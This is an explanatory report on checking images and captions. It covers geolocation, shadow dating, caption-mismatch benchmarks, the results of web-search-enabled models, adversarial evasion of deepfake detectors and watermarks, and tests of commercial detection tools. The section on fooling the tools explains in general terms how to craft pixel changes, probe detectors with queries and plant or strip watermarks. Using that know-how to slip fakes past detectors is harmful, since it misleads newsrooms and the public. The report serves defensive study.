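People shared a picture of a huge crowd that they said showed the Unite the Kingdom march of 16 May 2026. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) reports that the picture had been online since at least February. The picture also contained a SynthID watermark, so somebody had made or edited it with Google's AI tools.

The February date disproves the caption, whether the crowd is real or invented. It also disproves a second caption, which said the picture showed a Shakira concert at Copacabana Beach in Brazil, because that concert was on 2 May.

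The watermark is weaker evidence against the captions than the older copy, because a real photograph of the march could carry one after a minor AI edit. But if somebody had generated the picture on 17 May, there would have been no older copy to find, and the watermark would have been the best lead. Full Fact doesn't say who made the picture or whether it shows a real crowd, but it could reject both captions without knowing either.

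### Finding the place

When no earlier copy turns up, the checker can test whether the footage was filmed where the caption says. Geolocation starts with details that narrow down the area, such as shop signs, number plates and the side of the road people drive on. The checker then compares the order of the buildings, the roof shapes and the outline of any hills with satellite images and street-level photographs.

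Lines of sight can show where the camera was. If a church spire appears directly behind a water tower, the camera was somewhere on the straight line through both. Another pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. A mismatch between the footage and a satellite image does not necessarily rule out a location, because a building missing from the satellite image may be newer than the image.

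A multimodal model can suggest where to start looking by guessing where the footage was filmed. *Not Where You Think* (2026), a study of the privacy risk from such models, measured how far their guesses were from the true location.

| | Median error | Mean error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.2 km | 521 km | 25.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.9 km | 1,321 km | 17.0% | 48.4% |

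The means are so much larger than the medians because a few guesses are very far off. If nine guesses are each 9 km off and a tenth is 5,000 km off, the median error is 9 km and the mean is 508 km. A checker with a single picture can't tell whether the model's guess is close or very far off.

Errors also vary widely between models and tests. In *ERGeoBench* (2026), which covers nine models and three ways of viewing a scene, median errors ranged from about 5 km to more than 1,200 km. In *Learning to Wander* (2026), the most accurate model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, had a distance error of 134 km.

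Scores for specialised geolocation programs deserve more suspicion. These programs learn from or search large collections of pictures with known locations. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that in four of five benchmarks, most of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in those collections. A program could therefore do well by recognising a photographer's camera or habits.

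The researchers rebuilt the collection for a street-view benchmark so that it shared no photographers with the test pictures. The share of pictures that a program called PLONK placed in the right country fell from 73.2% to 46.6%, whereas removing the same number of pictures at random had made almost no difference. Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, two general models that don't use such a collection, then came first and second, as they also did on a benchmark of Flickr photographs. Checking an anonymous post is much more like the test without shared photographers, so a checker should probably start with a general model.

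Even when a model makes a good guess at the location, the checker still has to find the street and match the buildings. An error of 9 km can mean the wrong town, and only about a quarter of Gemini-3-Flash's guesses were within 1 km.

### Dating by shadow

Once the place is known, shadows can test the time. For an upright object on level ground,

tan(sun's elevation) = height / shadow length

If a 2 m post casts a 3.46 m shadow, the ratio of height to shadow length is 2/3.46 = 0.578, so the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Only the ratio matters, but measuring it on the photograph can mislead, because perspective stretches or shortens a shadow that points towards or away from the camera. It is often better to work out where the shadow ends and measure its length on a satellite image.

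An elevation of 30 degrees is not yet a time. The checker also needs the latitude and the date, which go into the standard formula

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead, and it depends on the date. It is 0 at the equinoxes and about 23.4 degrees north at the June solstice. The hour angle is how far the sun is from its highest point of the day, and it changes by 15 degrees per hour.

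At 45 degrees north on the March equinox, the first term is zero, so 0.5 = 0.707 × cos(hour angle), and the hour angle is 45 degrees. The picture was therefore taken three hours before or after solar noon. The shadow's direction shows which, because shadows there point roughly north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon. The checker has to line up the scene with a map to find that direction.

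Solar noon is rarely at 12:00 on the clock. It shifts by four minutes for each degree of longitude within a time zone, by up to about a quarter of an hour over the year, and by an hour with summer time. Free online calculators account for these differences. Measurement is a bigger source of error. In this example, a 10% error in the shadow's length changes the estimated time by 15 to 20 minutes.

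If the date is unknown, the same shadow fits many times. At 45 degrees north, the sun is also 30 degrees high about 4 hours and 40 minutes from solar noon at the June solstice. Even if the clock time is known, the shadow usually fits two dates, one on each side of a solstice. Shadows are therefore more useful for disproving a date than for establishing one. At the December solstice, the sun at this latitude never rises above about 21.6 degrees, so a 30-degree sun would rule out a caption with that date.

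### Why the picture alone isn't enough

Researchers have tried to automate the whole task with software that judges whether a picture and a caption belong together. Sometimes the picture is enough to show that the caption is false, as when a caption dates a photo of a snowy street in Rome to July, but most false captions are more plausible than that.

Ni illustrates the problem with a real aerial picture of a flood in Mabi, Japan, in July 2018, paired with an invented caption that places the flood in "City A" in 2025. The picture does show a flood, and changing the year in the caption doesn't change the pixels, so software given only the picture and caption can check only whether they seem to match. A news report about flooding in City A doesn't help either, because it contains no information about this picture. The record from the Japanese mapping agency that took the picture shows that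 the caption is false.

Some researchers still work on methods that compare only the picture and the caption. *UNMATCH* (2026) describes one and presents it as a complement to searching for evidence.

### Experiments with false captions

Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) built *NewsCLIPpings*, the largest of the common test sets, from captioned photographs published by the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. For each caption, software picked a different photograph that seemed to fit, such as one of the same person on another occasion or of a similar scene elsewhere. Every caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so it is impossible to tell from the caption alone whether the pairing is correct.

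People found it hard to spot images paired with false captions. Five workers judged each of 200 image-caption pairs and were told not to use a search engine. They accepted 96% of the true pairs but identified only 35% of the false ones. A model trained on the data was right about 66% of the time, the same as the workers overall.

The false pairs in *NewsCLIPpings* are artificial, since nobody had posted them to deceive. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) instead uses 338 cases from the fact-checkers at Snopes and Reuters. One is a photograph of a railway bridge that collapsed in Russia's Murmansk region in 2020, which people had passed off as damage from the war in Ukraine. *VERITE* pairs each photograph with its true caption and its false one. It also pairs most of the true captions with a similar but wrong photograph, which for the Murmansk caption shows a collapsed bridge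 in Chile. Of the resulting 1,000 pairs, 338 are true.

This design prevents a shortcut that had spoiled earlier tests. On an older set of Twitter posts, a model that used only the pictures scored 83.7%, higher than any of the models that also used the text.

*COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) automates more of what a human checker does. The system runs a reverse image search and collects the text that accompanies matching pictures. It also looks for Wikipedia entries that fit the people and landmarks in the picture, and has a multimodal model describe the scene. A language model uses these results to work out the picture's true context, including its source, date, place and event. The system then compares that context with the caption.

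On *NewsCLIPpings*, the better of COVE's two versions scored 87.9% and the best rival scored 93.5%. But COVE beat the same rival on 624 pictures from real fact checks, each paired with its false caption and an accurate one written by GPT-4. COVE's best score there was 58.2% and the rival's was 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. COVE caught 83% of the false captions but also rejected 67% of the accurate ones.

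The drop is large because the photographs in *NewsCLIPpings* are easier to trace. They come from news sites, so a search often finds the original page, sometimes with the exact caption. Searches for pictures from real fact checks tend to return messier pages in several languages, or none.

COVE's main difficulty is finding out what a picture shows. When the researchers gave it the true context, its accuracy on the real cases rose to 95.9%, although this figure is somewhat inflated because GPT-4 had written the accurate captions from the same information. In a sample of COVE's mistakes, wrong or missing context explained 94%, and faulty reasoning about correct context explained about 1%.

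*NewsRECON* deals with pictures for which reverse image search finds nothing. It searches more than 80,000 news articles for reports of events that resemble the scene, then gives the three best matches to a multimodal model. For the 172 pictures without search results, this worked better than COVE at estimating date and place. On a separate set of *New York Times* photographs, the best combination named the exact place for 35.5% and the exact date for 4.8%. The models tested were small, and larger ones may do better, but a street scene usually contains more clues to its location than to its date.

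### What changes when software can search

The newest scores on several of these tests are from Ni, whose system correctly judged 91.5% of the pairs from *NewsCLIPpings* and 77.4% of those in *VERITE*. The *VERITE* score is only 11.2 points above the 66.2% that answering "false" every time would get.

Ni also took 600 posts from three benchmarks and changed the evidence that the system received with each.

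| Evidence supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full evidence | 84.6% |
| Irrelevant pages added | 82.8% |
| Misleading pages added | 78.2% |
| Three-quarters of the key evidence removed | 75.6% |
| No outside evidence | 64.3% |

Without outside evidence, the system was less than one percentage point better than a much simpler version of itself. Letting it decline to judge some posts also helped. When it left out the fifth of posts for which it had the least evidence, its error rate on the rest was 8.5%, compared with 13.8% when it left out those with the lowest ordinary confidence scores.

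*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 1,000 claims from the first three months of 2026, once from memory and once with web search. The models could use only pages published before each claim, so they couldn't read its fact check.

| | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
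| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 69.8% | 86.7% |

Half of the claims were false or misleading, and the other half were corrected versions that AI models had written. "Not enough information" counted as a wrong answer, which is how a model could score below 50%. This also makes the first column a poor guide to which model to trust without search. Claude scored lower in that column than either Gemini model, but it did better than both on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

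The claims include text without pictures and fabricated images as well as false captions, so these percentages aren't rates for miscaptioned photographs. Whether search helped more with images or text depended on the model. On the same measure, search cut Claude's errors by 70% for claims with images and 46% for claims with text alone, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 55% and 75%, respectively.

Models without search also did much worse on claims that appeared after their training data ended, so older benchmarks overstate how well these models would handle a picture posted today.

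## Experiments in which someone tries to fool the tools

Most damage to posted pictures is accidental, as when people take screenshots or platforms recompress uploads. In *adversarial manipulation*, someone alters a file to make a tool give the wrong answer. A detector that copes well with accidental damage may still fail against deliberate changes. For example, the NTIRE 2026 challenge used random distortions, so the winner's good results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an adversary.

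### A small change that crosses the threshold

Write f(x) for the score a detector gives to picture x, and τ for its threshold. The tool flags the picture when f(x) ≥ τ. Someone who wants to pass off a flagged fake as genuine needs a change δ such that

f(x + δ) < τ, with no pixel changed by more than ε

where ε is small enough that people won't notice. To make a genuine photograph look fake, they need f(x + δ) ≥ τ instead. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which presents an image detector, uses a looser condition: the altered picture must keep its visual quality and its content.

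Such changes exist because a detector adds up faint evidence from a huge number of pixels. A very simple detector might multiply the brightness of each of 480,000 pixels by a weight, either +0.001 or −0.001, and add the results to get a score. People can't see a change of one brightness level in each pixel. If the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √480,000, or about 0.7. If every change pushes the score the same way, it moves by 0.001 × 480,000, or 480.

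Trained networks are far more complicated, but they share this weakness to some degree. Ordinary training pictures contain almost no changes of the coordinated kind, so a network has no reason to learn to ignore them. (This is separate from the total variation limit, which holds even for the best possible detector.)

### What the adversary knows

An attacker needs information about the detector to choose the direction of each change. If they have the trained detector, they can calculate the direction. If they can only submit pictures and see the answers, they have to find it by trial and error. If they have no access, they can practise on a different detector and hope that both make the same mistakes.

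Attempts to fool detectors often succeed. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) used three established methods to alter pictures to fool five detectors of face swaps and similar edits. A detector gave the wrong verdict on 86% of the pictures when they designed the changes using that same detector, and on 69% even when they used one of the other four.

Those detectors date from 2017 to 2023, but newer ones are vulnerable too. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest image processing described on public websites made six recent detectors miss 25% to 100% of the AI-generated images that each had caught before processing.

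### What a successful attempt would do to a news report

If an adversary gets a fake picture of a police officer beating a protester past a detector, a news site may report a beating that never happened and cite the detector in its defence. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* points out the paradox that the better a detector usually performs, the more people trust it when it misses a fake.

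The adversary might instead make a genuine photograph look fake. The site could then drop a true story, and the police could quote the detector's result in their denial. According to *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021), this matters especially to groups that document abuses, which want detectors partly so that nobody can dismiss real evidence.

The other two aims are to remove the watermark from an AI-generated picture and to add one to a genuine photograph. Removing the watermark takes away the best evidence of the picture's origin, so the site has to rely on weaker methods. Adding one can make a genuine photograph, of a beating for example, look AI-generated.

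A newsroom that interprets results correctly has some protection against watermark removal, because it already treats a missing watermark as weak evidence. It is much more exposed to planted watermarks, because it has good reason to trust a watermark that a tool detects. Planting may therefore do more harm than removal each time it succeeds, even if it happens less often.

### Training on altered images

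The most common defence is to add altered pictures, correctly labelled, to a detector's training set. *Media Integrity and Authentication* reports that this cut adversaries' success rate from 41% to 2% when they couldn't see the detector's inner workings.

Serrano and colleagues tested the defence under more varied conditions. The table shows their broadest version, in which they trained each detector on pictures altered by all three methods, with the alterations designed using all five detectors.

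| Pictures | Detector used to design the changes | Wrong verdicts, ordinary training | Wrong verdicts, training on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collection | The one under test | 85.7% | 5.2% |
| Familiar collection | A different one | 68.7% | 6.2% |
| Unfamiliar collection | The one under test | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Unfamiliar collection | A different one | 55.8% | 57.0% |

The defence worked very well on pictures from the training collection but not at all on pictures from another. Some of the errors in the lower rows would have happened anyway, because the detectors were also worse at sorting unaltered pictures from that second collection (an AUC of about 80%, compared with 95%). But pictures that reach a newsroom will rarely resemble a detector's training set, so the lower rows are the better guide to how the defence would perform there.

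The defence also depended on knowing the adversary's method. Detectors trained on pictures from all three methods, designed with that same detector, misjudged only 1.1% of the pictures in the first row's conditions. When the researchers left one method out of the training and then tested with it, the detectors misjudged 30% to 36%.

Even the good results may be too optimistic, because the researchers designed all the test pictures using the original detectors, before the extra training. A real adversary could adapt to the retrained detectors, and *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to expect the defence to lose its value over time.

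Still, the extra training hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pictures, so developers have little reason to skip it. Watermarks are harder to protect. Gowal and colleagues also train SynthID's networks against likely attacks, but they say that resisting many kinds of attack at once makes either the system perform worse or the watermark more visible.

### Combining detectors

Fooling several detectors at once is harder than fooling one, but how much harder depends on whether the detectors share weaknesses. Suppose an altered fake has a 50% chance of getting past each of three detectors. Its chance of getting past all three is 12.5% if their mistakes are independent, but still 50% if they all make the same mistakes.

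Real detectors are somewhere between these extremes. *RAID* (2025) is a collection of about 72,000 images altered to fool seven detectors together. According to Shahjahan and colleagues, some of them also fool other detectors.

Combining detectors also raises the false-alarm rate, as it did on *WildAIGC-Bench*. If three detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine photographs and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of the photographs get at least one flag. These extra false alarms are a serious drawback when few posters are trying to evade detection.

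Developers can also combine several kinds of evidence inside one detector. Shahjahan and colleagues tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on fakes that other researchers had designed to escape detection. Six had accuracies between 48.7% and 66.0%, and the best had 81.9%. The best one already compared each picture with a copy whose patches had been shuffled. Shahjahan and colleagues modified it to also rotate those patches at random and to examine the statistics of fine patterns and the noise left after removing the scene. Its accuracy rose to 97.15%.

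Part of that gain may come from the new version's training data, which included ordinary fakes from the same source as the altered ones, whereas the researchers tested the original detector as released. The original had scored only 80.8% on a comparable set of ordinary fakes, so unfamiliar pictures seem to have been a bigger problem for it than deliberate manipulation. The test did not include partly edited pictures or adversaries who know the new design.

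### Limiting queries

An adversary who can see only a detector's answers needs many tries to fool it. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that someone with unlimited tries would need about 1,000 on average to beat a detector that is 99.9% accurate, assuming each try has an independent 0.1% chance of success. On the same assumption, a limit of 20 tries would cut the chance of success to about 2%.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends limiting how often each user can run a detection tool, and giving access only to known partners because the limit fails if an adversary can open more accounts. It also recommends returning a plain "fake" or "real" without a score. An adversary who sees a score fall from 0.92 to 0.88 knows that a change helped, but can't learn this from a verdict that stays "fake". Without the score, though, honest users can't tell a borderline result from a clear one.

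A service can also watch for suspicious series of queries, such as many nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that this can flag innocent users, such as someone submitting stills from a security camera. A journalist who tries several frames of one clip, or the same picture with and without its caption, would produce a similar pattern.

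None of these limits stops people who practise on their own detector. Serrano and colleagues designed some of their changes with a different detector, and those changes required no queries to the one under test.

### Should detectors be public?

Keeping a detector private makes it harder to fool. Leibowicz and colleagues, who consulted ten people from news organisations, technology companies and human-rights work, rank five options from most to least exposed: publishing the trained detector, offering a service that anyone can query without limit, publishing the design without the trained network, offering a service with controlled access, and keeping the detector's existence secret within the organisation.

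The argument for keeping detectors secret is that publishing them helps forgers as well as the people trying to catch them. Determined adversaries can use a published detector to check their fakes, and developers can train new generators against it, even if they only want better pictures. People who fight fraud have long relied on keeping their methods obscure temporarily. The same concern applies to test collections. *ManipShield* (2025), which presents a test collection for edited images, acknowledges that malicious users could study the collection to find detectors' weaknesses.

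Supporters of openness reply that if developers share too little, fewer researchers will work on detection and most defenders will fall behind. Leibowicz and colleagues add that restricted access could leave journalists in poorer countries with almost no detection tools. Secret detectors are also hard to check. Two independent teams could measure B-Free's false-alarm rate, and discover how much it varied, only because both could run it.

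Keeping a weak detector secret doesn't make it reliable either. In a 2020 contest that Facebook funded, the entry that did best on the company's own test clips was about 83% accurate there but only 57% accurate on clips from real users, which nobody had made to evade detection. The best entry on the users' clips was about 65% accurate.

Using a private detector also reveals information about it. When a platform removes a post within seconds, the poster learns that something in the post was detected. Publishing only overall figures keeps the result for each file secret, so nobody is warned about a particular file.

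Leibowicz and colleagues propose a compromise in which a few trusted organisations hold the strongest detectors and vetted journalists get limited access to weaker ones. When a picture could do serious harm, a journalist would send it to someone with a stronger detector. This is sensible, but it gives a lot of power to whoever does the vetting, and an adversary could get access to a detector with one stolen password.

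The evidence supports more openness about detectors' error rates than about the detectors themselves. To interpret a flag, a newsroom needs to know how often the detector wrongly flags genuine pictures, but it doesn't need to know how the detector works. Independent testers with controlled access could publish that error rate without releasing the detector. Keeping the detector secret would still give only partial protection, because changes designed using a different detector succeeded 69% of the time on familiar pictures, compared with 86% for changes designed using the detector itself.

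### Evidence from outside the file

The strongest defence is to require evidence from outside the file, such as a second camera angle, a witness, or confirmation that the politician in the picture was in the country that day. Altering a fake's pixels can't produce this evidence, so the defence also works against methods that nobody has thought of yet. Its weakness is that other footage may take hours to find or may not exist.

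Gowal and colleagues suggest that companies store a fingerprint of every picture their generators make. The watermark checker would then accept a watermark as genuine only if the picture also matched a stored fingerprint, which a photograph with a planted watermark normally wouldn't. Storage is expensive and false matches increase as the collection grows, so a company might delete fingerprints after a limited time. It could then no longer use them to tell a planted watermark from a real one.

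*Reject and Report* (2026) proposes a watermark tied to what the picture shows, so that its checking software can report a forgery as well as reject it. Compressing or resizing a marked picture doesn't count as forgery, because the scene stays the same. But the paper assumes that the adversary can't query the checking software, which would rule out a public detector. *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company releases a watermark reader to the public.

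Adversaries can also try to stop a search from matching a picture to its earlier copy. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) strengthens the fingerprints used for matching and offers a mathematical guarantee against small changes. The software adds random noise to the picture many times and measures how often the match survives. If *p* is a cautious estimate of that share and σ is the strength of the noise, no change smaller than

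R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can break the match, where Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

For example, if σ is 10 brightness levels and the image still matches at least 97.7% of the time, R is 10 × 2, or 20. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences, so altering 400 pixels by one level each reaches the limit of 20. Cropping the image or adding a caption changes it far more. The guarantee is valuable because it covers every small change, including ones designed by an expert, but a checker still has to try different crops and frames.

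*Media Integrity and Authentication* considers a digital signature on the original file the only reliable protection for a genuine photograph that somebody calls fake. The Nikon case shows that even the signature's reliability depends on the camera. Without a signature, the photographer's other shots of the scene may be the best evidence that the photograph is genuine.

### How often people try

A laboratory success rate shows what happens when somebody tries to fool a detector, and says nothing about how many posters try. If a detector normally catches a share r of fakes, a share a of posters attempt evasion, and a share s of those attempts succeed on fakes it would have caught, then

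recall in practice = r × (1 − a × s)

Suppose a tool detects 60% of fakes when nobody tries to fool it, and that trying to fool it hides half of the fakes it would otherwise detect. If 2% of the people posting fakes try, the detection rate falls only to 59.4%. If half of them try, it falls to 45%.

Laboratory figures can also exaggerate how often these attacks succeed. Li and colleagues produced up to five versions of each image with each technique and counted a success if any version got past the detector. Their headline range covers only the best technique against each detector, and the average technique worked on 3% to 23% of the images. Someone posting a single picture, without knowing which detector will check it, would probably do worse than the best figures suggest.

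There seems to be no published count of how often people who post misleading pictures try to evade detection, though there are signs that some want to. *Media Integrity and Authentication* cites October 2025 reports of websites offering to remove the visible watermark from Sora 2 clips, and some of the public pages that Li and colleagues collected openly discuss avoiding detection. But a page offering a service doesn't show how many people use it, or whether those users are trying to deceive anyone.

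Attempts to fool the tools are hard to count because a successful one may leave no trace and a failed one can look like ordinary damage. Platforms could learn more from their own records. Many nearly identical versions of a picture uploaded by one account would be a useful warning sign, though innocent users do this too.

Many people who post misleading images or video don't need to evade detection. Miscaptioned footage, the largest group in CONVEX, is itself genuine, and many fakes in *WildAIGC-Bench* got past most of the tools although the researchers had done nothing to disguise them. People have the strongest reason to evade detection when they expect experts to examine their pictures, as a government denying an atrocity would. *Media Integrity and Authentication* predicts that governments and organised criminals will be able to defeat watermarks, fingerprints and signed records. A low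 rate of evasion across a whole platform would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had tried to fool the tools with a particular picture that could start a war.

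## Tests of the tools that journalists and the public use

Most people who check a picture upload it to a website or a chatbot and read the answer, rather than running a detector themselves. The company behind the product has already set the detection threshold, decided which files to accept and chosen the wording of the result. Each choice can introduce errors that a test of the underlying model would miss. Tests of finished products include those errors, but these tests tend to be small, so a gap of a few percentage points between two products is weak evidence that one is better.

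### Free tools in the hands of investigators

Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested six free tools with two investigators who had analysed images for law enforcement. Three are forensic platforms: FotoForensics, Forensically and the image-analysis part of the InVID-WeVerify plugin. They display maps of error levels, noise, compression or copied areas, which the user has to interpret. The other three, FaceOnLive, Bitmind and DecopyAI, are classifiers, which return a verdict of real or fake with a confidence score.

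The researchers knew the correct answer for every picture because each came from a research collection or a known generator. They ran the forensic platforms on 100 pictures and checked the verdicts only after each platform had processed the whole set. They ran the classifiers on a different set of 150. One investigator had first judged those 150 by eye, without knowing which were fake and with no aid except zooming in.

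| | Pictures | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 63 fake, 37 genuine | 83% | 30% |
| FotoForensics | the same 100 | 84% | 43% |
| InVID-WeVerify | the same 100 | 87% | 62% |
| FaceOnLive | 90 fake, 60 genuine | 70% | 8% |
| Bitmind | the same 150 | 52% | 8% |
| DecopyAI | the same 150 | 48% | 7% |
| One investigator, by eye | the same 150 | 94% | 7% |

If 100 of 1,000 pictures were fake and the tools performed as they did in testing, InVID-WeVerify would catch 87 fakes and wrongly flag about 560 genuine pictures, so only 13% of its flags would be right. FaceOnLive would catch 70 fakes and wrongly flag about 75 genuine pictures, so roughly half its flags would be right. But FaceOnLive's false-alarm rate is based on just 60 genuine pictures, five of which it wrongly flagged, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 18%.

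The forensic platforms raise so many false alarms because they react to any processing. Rettinger and colleagues deliberately included genuine photographs that had been cropped, brightened or resized, and these made up about half of the genuine ones in the first set.

InVID-WeVerify's documentation advises users to rely on agreement between several maps, which helps only if the maps respond to different things. On one unaltered photograph, error level analysis and several compression tests all marked the same area, and the cause was a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background. Forensically lets users adjust the sensitivity of each test, which may be why it had the fewest false alarms of the three platforms. Its copy detector still mistook repeated architectural details for pasted ones. (The paper also breaks the forensic results down by type of fake, but those groups add up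 to 72 pictures rather than 63, so the overall rates are safer to use.)

How many fakes the classifiers missed depended heavily on which generator made them. DecopyAI detected all ten faces from StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from StarGAN2, although both are older generators of the same general type. All three classifiers missed all ten pictures from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. Ten pictures is a small sample, but a tool that normally detected a third of HeyGen's pictures would miss ten in a row less than 2% of the time. Confidence scores often stayed high when a classifier labeled a fake as real, so they didn't help identify these errors.

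### How far the human result goes

The investigator was right about 94% of the 150 pictures, compared with 79% for FaceOnLive, the best classifier. However, the comparison involved only one investigator and didn't include the forensic platforms, which ran on other pictures and needed an investigator to interpret their results.

The fakes were also fairly easy to spot compared with current ones. Many came from older face generators, and the newest named image model was Midjourney's version 6. The investigator often spotted them by mismatched eyes, badly drawn teeth or weapons with missing parts, errors that newer generators make less often. The reviewers in Liang and colleagues' test recognised only 60% of clips from newer video generators. Those reviewers were judging video and may have had less training, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference comes from the generators.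 Still, 94% is too high a figure to expect for a picture made this year.

When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time, only slightly more often than the investigator alone (94%). When they disagreed, the investigator was right in 83% to 89% of cases, depending on the classifier. Usually the investigator had recognised a fake that the classifier had labelled real. For pictures like these, a "real" label from a free classifier is a poor reason for a trained person to drop a specific doubt.

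The classifiers took about 3 to 7 seconds per picture, compared with 43 for the investigator. Rettinger and colleagues therefore suggest screening with a classifier first and then analysing the flagged pictures with a forensic platform. If FaceOnLive and Forensically made independent errors, this sequence would cut the false-alarm rate to about 2.5%, but it would catch only 58% of the fakes, because FaceOnLive would miss 30 of every 100 at the first step. The sequence suits someone with thousands of files and little time, but a journalist with one important picture should run the forensic analysis even if the classifier doesn't flag it.

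In a later conference abstract, Rettinger and colleagues recommend the tools for early triage but advise against treating them as standalone evidence. They also recommend referring a case for further review when a person and a tool disagree.

### Commercial products and political fakes

Paid products might do better, since their makers can afford to keep retraining them. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial products on 232 images and three on 173 videos in *Fit for Purpose?*. The files came from a database of political deepfakes and of posts that people had called fake, mostly from the United States. All had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025.

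The correct labels for these files are less certain than those for pictures from a laboratory. Ten hired annotators first judged each file by eye, without searching the web. Researchers who specialise in political deepfakes then rechecked the files that fewer than eight annotators had called fake, partly by using fact-checking sites. A genuine file that eight annotators mistook for a fake could therefore keep the wrong label. The researchers also left out files whose authenticity seemed too hard to determine, so the set is probably easier than what reaches a newsroom. They counted memes, cartoons and ordinary photo edits as fake, which is arguably unfair to tools designed to detect only AI-generated content.

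About 86% of the images and 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that labeled every file "fake" would have been right that often. Four of the nine products were more accurate than such a program on images, and none were on videos. Accuracy is therefore of little use here for judging how well a product recognizes genuine files. Lin and colleagues also report the share of fakes that each product missed, and for most products the number of genuine files wrongly labeled fake can be calculated from that share and the accuracy.

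| Product | Medium | Fakes caught | Genuine files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 94.5% | 4 of 32 |
| Is It AI | Images | 88.0% | 0 of 31 |
| AI or Not | Images | 88.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Hive | Images | 81.5% | 1 of 32 |
| Winston | Images | 56.5% | 2 of 32 |
| Deepfake Detector | Images | 41.5% | 0 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Videos | 83.0% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive | Videos | 34.0% | 3 of 32 |

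On images, the best products did far better than the visual detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench*, which caught 28% of fakes on average. This is probably partly because companies update their products. Most of the fakes also dated from 2023 and 2024, so by September 2025 the companies had had at least several months to train on output from the same generators. With only 32 items in the genuine group, one false alarm is a rate of 3%, but a product with a true rate of 10% could easily have produced the same result.

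AI or Not seems to have improved on social media images. In Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023), which used 100 real and 100 AI-generated images, the tool handled visible watermarks well but struggled with compressed files. In the 2025 test, where most of the images were low-resolution copies from platforms, it detected 88% of the fakes. The two tests used different images, so they are only weak evidence of improvement.

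Both tools did much worse on video. AI or Not caught most of the fakes but wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine clips, while Hive wrongly flagged few genuine clips but missed two-thirds of the fakes.

Hive's AUC on the videos was 78%, so it tended to give fakes higher scores than real videos. Much of its error came from the cutoff. It returned only a probability for video, and a user who treats 50% as the cutoff, as most people would, misses fakes that scored 30% or 40%. Three of the four products with the lowest accuracy on images also returned a probability without a verdict. A lower cutoff might have helped, but Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users have no set of files known to be real or fake that they could use to find a better one. The mix of fakes also keeps changing, so a cutoff that works this year may not work next year.

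Several of the companies advertised accuracies above 98%, but four of the nine image products scored below 65% in this test. CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) quotes Hive's website as advertising "human-level accuracy". Hive was 84% accurate on these images, two percentage points below the program that always answers "fake", and 45% accurate on the videos.

### Files that a tool refuses

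Some products don't accept every file. Incode, which companies mainly use to check people's identities, rejects a picture if it finds no face or the face is too small. BrandWell accepts only three common image formats. A European Broadcasting Union (EBU) guide to AI companies' own detectors also lists limits on file size, including one of 100 MB.

Lin and colleagues calculated each product's accuracy only on the files it accepted, which can make a product that accepts few files look more useful than it is. If a product accepts 60 of 100 files and classifies 54 correctly, its published accuracy is 90%, but it has given a correct answer for only 54 of the 100. Incode had the second-highest accuracy on images in the test, at 91%. Its AUC was 53%, barely better than chance at ranking fakes above genuine images, so its high accuracy mostly reflects how many of the images were fake.

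A detector should return an error message, rather than a guess, for files it isn't designed to assess. If someone uploads a fake picture of a stolen ballot box to a detector designed for faces, a low score could look like evidence that the picture is real.

Older free detectors did worst. Lin and colleagues tested three from a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and one missed 99% of the fake images. The programme had ended some time before, and the detectors may not have been updated since. The twelve academic detectors, trained mainly on faces, did better, but their highest AUC was 75% for images and 74% for video.

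### Genuine photographs that products call fake

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested only for false alarms. In April and May 2026, it ran 15 photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran through Hive, AI or Not, ZeroGPT, Sightengine and ScamAI. NewsGuard knew the photographs were authentic because credible news outlets had published all 15.

The five products wrongly labeled real photographs as AI-generated in 10 of 75 checks (13%). One product made six of those mistakes in 15 checks (40%), and the other four made the remaining four in 60 checks. Because the test included no fakes, a product that answered "real" every time would have had a perfect score.

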